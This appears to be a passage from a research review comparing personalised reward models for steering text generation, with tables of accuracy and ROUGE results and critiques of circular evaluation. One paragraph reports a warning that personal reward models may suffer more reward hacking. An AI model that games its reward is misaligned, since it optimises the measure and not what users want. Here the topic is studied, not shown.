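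On PRISM, the pooled model predicted real people's choices better than every personal method did. The main results use only one test comparison per new user, because calculating policy accuracy took a lot of compute. An appendix gives reward accuracy on all the test comparisons.

| Method | Reward accuracy, one comparison per user | Reward accuracy, all comparisons | Policy accuracy, 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
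| Pooled, last token | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | – |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |

The pooled model's accuracy is 13 points lower on the full test set than on the subset of 139 comparisons. That gap is more than three times the standard error for a random sample of that size, so the subset was probably easier in some systematic way. On the full set, the pooled model leads PReF by less than two points. Lee and colleagues found similarly small gaps on PRISM, but there VRF beat the pooled model. The best methods therefore differ little in how well they predict real people's choices, and the two teams' results conflict on whether personal rewards help at all.

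The correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy on PRISM ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues describe "a complete ranking inversion", because VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite much lower reward accuracy than the pooled model. But VPL led by only 1.9 points with the smallest base model and 1.2 with the next smallest, and it was slightly behind with the two largest.

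The personal methods performed poorly partly because they were applied to different data. PReF's published PRISM results came from simulated users who judged the same pairs. Rezk and colleagues trained it on about 27,000 real choices, where users had almost no pairs in common, and changed how it computes its starting values. They also report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of a known problem in how it prepares the data. That may explain why LoRe's ten-point lead disappeared in later tests.

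### Writing titles

On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues compared the titles each method generated for new abstracts with those the abstracts' authors wrote. The strongest competing method used no reward model and put eight of the author's past comparisons in the prompt, either chosen at random or retrieved for their relevance to the new abstract.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 3B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
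|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled, last token | 85.0% | 69.1% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Pooled, average over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 31.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 40.8 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
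| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the 7B model, retrieved examples scored almost three points above the best reward. For a ten-word title, the gain over no personalisation is about a third of a word. With the 0.5B model, examples in the prompt made the titles slightly worse. At 1.5B they made almost no difference (44.0 against 43.8), while the best rewards reached 45.5. Small models seem unable to use the examples. For the larger models, adding more than eight examples improved the titles further.

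Prompting needs no training and adds only the work of processing a longer prompt. It is equivalent to reward-based steering at β = 1 with a log-ratio as the reward. The comparison is therefore between a reward implicit in a 7B model's own probabilities and one from a separate 0.5B network.

It is less clear how much of the gain is specific to the author. Random examples from the author account for 2.0 of the 3.4 points gained over no personalisation, and choosing relevant ones adds the other 1.4. The examples show the author's style, but also the usual form of an academic title and the vocabulary of a field. The comparison doesn't include a prompt with another author's examples on the same topic, which would have separated these effects.

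None of the ranking measures predicted the quality of the titles. The Kendall correlation with ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11 for reward accuracy and between −0.16 and −0.02 for policy accuracy. The pooled model that averages over tokens had the highest policy accuracy of any guided method and some of the worst titles. Ranking two finished titles is easier than generating one, because a decoder has to compare fragments that differ in one token, and each mistake changes all the later comparisons.

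The correlation may also be missing because the rewards had little influence on the text. The last-token pooled model and LoRe differ by 19 points in reward accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores match to within 0.04 for every base model. Rezk and colleagues describe the outputs of such methods as identical. If they trained each method three times, the averages and spreads for PReF, the per-user networks and LoRe's alternating version all fit two runs at about 45.9 and one worse run. Most runs therefore seem to have produced much the same titles whichever reward guided them, probably because the reward weights, chosen partly for fluent text, gave the rewards little effect. With so little effect, reward accuracy could not have predicted quality, even if a better reward would help a decoder that relied on it more.

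### Judging text with the reward that steered it

Researchers can also evaluate steering by checking whether steered text gets a higher reward than unsteered text. Rezk and colleagues call this circular when the same reward model is used for both steering and evaluation. GenARM's steered titles got a higher reward from its own reward model than the unsteered titles in 99.8% of cases with the 7B base model and 100.0% with the smaller base models, but their ROUGE-1 scores were slightly lower for three of the four base models.

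GenARM's result follows almost directly from its method, because its decoder favours tokens that are probable under its reward model, and the reward is the sum of their log-probabilities. The steered text would therefore nearly always win, even if the reward model had learned from random choices. The reward gains that Khanov and colleagues reported have the same weakness. Accuracy on held-out comparisons avoids this circularity because the reward model did not help write the responses.

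The win rates also show two kinds of failure. For the last-token pooled model and GenARM, steering raised the reward almost every time but barely affected ROUGE-1. For VPL, the steered titles won only 48% to 51% of the time by VPL's own reward, so the decoder failed to increase even the reward.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward hacking may be worse for personal reward models because they learn from limited and narrow feedback. Rezk and colleagues' figures don't test this well. The pooled methods have the most inflated win rates, but a personal reward that has little effect on the text can't cause much hacking.

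### How far the result reaches

The study is good evidence against choosing a reward for guided decoding by reward accuracy alone, but weaker evidence against user rewards in general, because academic titles are short and the abstract already determines many of their words. An author might also prefer a title they hadn't thought of, which would score lower on word overlap.

The decoding rule matters even more. It scores unfinished text using personal reward models that were trained only on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues proved that such training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. Rezk and colleagues respond that GenARM, whose reward is a sum of token scores, did no better. But their GenARM was pooled across users, so no guided method in the study combined a user's own reward with training designed for token scores.

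They excluded best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personal text generation. But running it on titles of a dozen words would have taken little compute and shown whether the rewards or the decoding rule was at fault.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of small ranking networks. They gave a 7B base model information about the user in its prompt, such as three of an author's past abstracts and titles, and compared the output with a reference text. The user had written the references for short texts such as paper titles, but a language model had written those for long answers to questions. The possible gain from selection is the difference in ROUGE-L between a single sample and the best of 64 candidates. The best of four general-purpose reward models captured 2% of this gain on paper titles and at most 23% on any of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions,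 the selected response was no better than a single sample.

A reward model trained on how closely candidates matched the reference texts captured between 22% and 70%. A better reward therefore produced better text when the training target matched the goal and the reward model scored finished responses. This result is partly due to using the same measure for training and testing. However, the small ranking network also beat all four general-purpose reward models on all nine datasets by BLEU, a different measure of overlap. The same candidate out of 64 ranks best on both measures in only 12% to 37% of cases. The prompt already included user information when these gains were measured, so a system can use both that information and a reward model.

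### Verdicts from real and simulated users

The most direct positive evidence comes from people who judged new text themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited volunteers from among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the adapted answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time. The system rewrote the default answer in many styles and picked one version using the volunteer's estimated reward, so the reward never steered individual tokens. Some volunteers chose the adapted answer almost every time, while others had little preference. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their features may not have covered what these latter volunteers cared about.

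The study did not include a randomly chosen rewrite as a control. Pădurean and colleagues' larger study had a similar control, and people preferred the selected candidate to the default about twice as often as they preferred a random candidate to the default. However, each estimated reward covered only a single request.

In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues steered generation token by token. They used Value Augmented Sampling, which predicts the final reward from a prefix instead of applying the reward model to the unfinished text. A language model judge chose the steered responses over unsteered ones 76.7% of the time after five choices from each PRISM user, and 80.2% after ten. The rate was 61.9% with prompts that the PRISM participants had written for themselves.

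This appears to contradict Rezk and colleagues' result for prompting, but the prompts differed. Written instructions describe what users think they want, whereas past examples show what they wrote or chose. Language models also made both the training choices and the final judgments, which gave the learned reward an advantage over instructions from real people.

Lee and colleagues found that reward accuracy carried over to generated text when they used best-of-N for new PRISM users. VRF had the highest reward accuracy and the largest gain in win rate, even for users with only three to five comparisons. The original participants did not judge the new responses, so the evidence for better text is indirect.

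### A benchmark with personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of reward models, built from 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has criteria drawn from the user's own account of what they need. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the criteria and one that avoids them. Human annotators checked both answers, but the users did not choose between them.

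On a five-point scale, annotators rated the chosen answers at 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the personal criteria and the rejected ones at about 1.5. The chosen answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the researchers say the pairs differ only in personal fit. A reward model can therefore do better than chance by recognising general quality.

Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Given the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the difficulty is in working out what those criteria are. Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to predict the criteria from those questions first recovered the lost accuracy and often added a little more.

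Methods designed for personal rewards were not clearly better than the others. An eight-billion-parameter version of VPL reached 63% to 71% with a description of the user, while a pooled three-billion-parameter model reached 69% to 71% without one. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test VPL's intended use, inferring a user's taste from several of their choices.

Ma, Gao and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of generated text. Six general reward models each selected the best of 16 responses from a small base model, and a larger language model scored the selections against the user's criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older personal benchmarks based on PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They conclude that their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward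 model will steer generation, but six models are far too few to support this, because correlations between unrelated rankings of six items have a standard deviation of 0.45.

One model accounts for much of the mismatch. InternLM2 1.8B identified the answer written for the user only about 54% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the six, but its selections ranked second. Without it, the correlation would be 0.70. Its selections scored 0.219 on average, compared with 0.226 for the most accurate model and 0.136 for the base model alone, so it delivered most of the improvement that the most accurate model did. Much of that improvement may come from general qualities, such as covering more of the question, which would satisfy many users' criteria at once.
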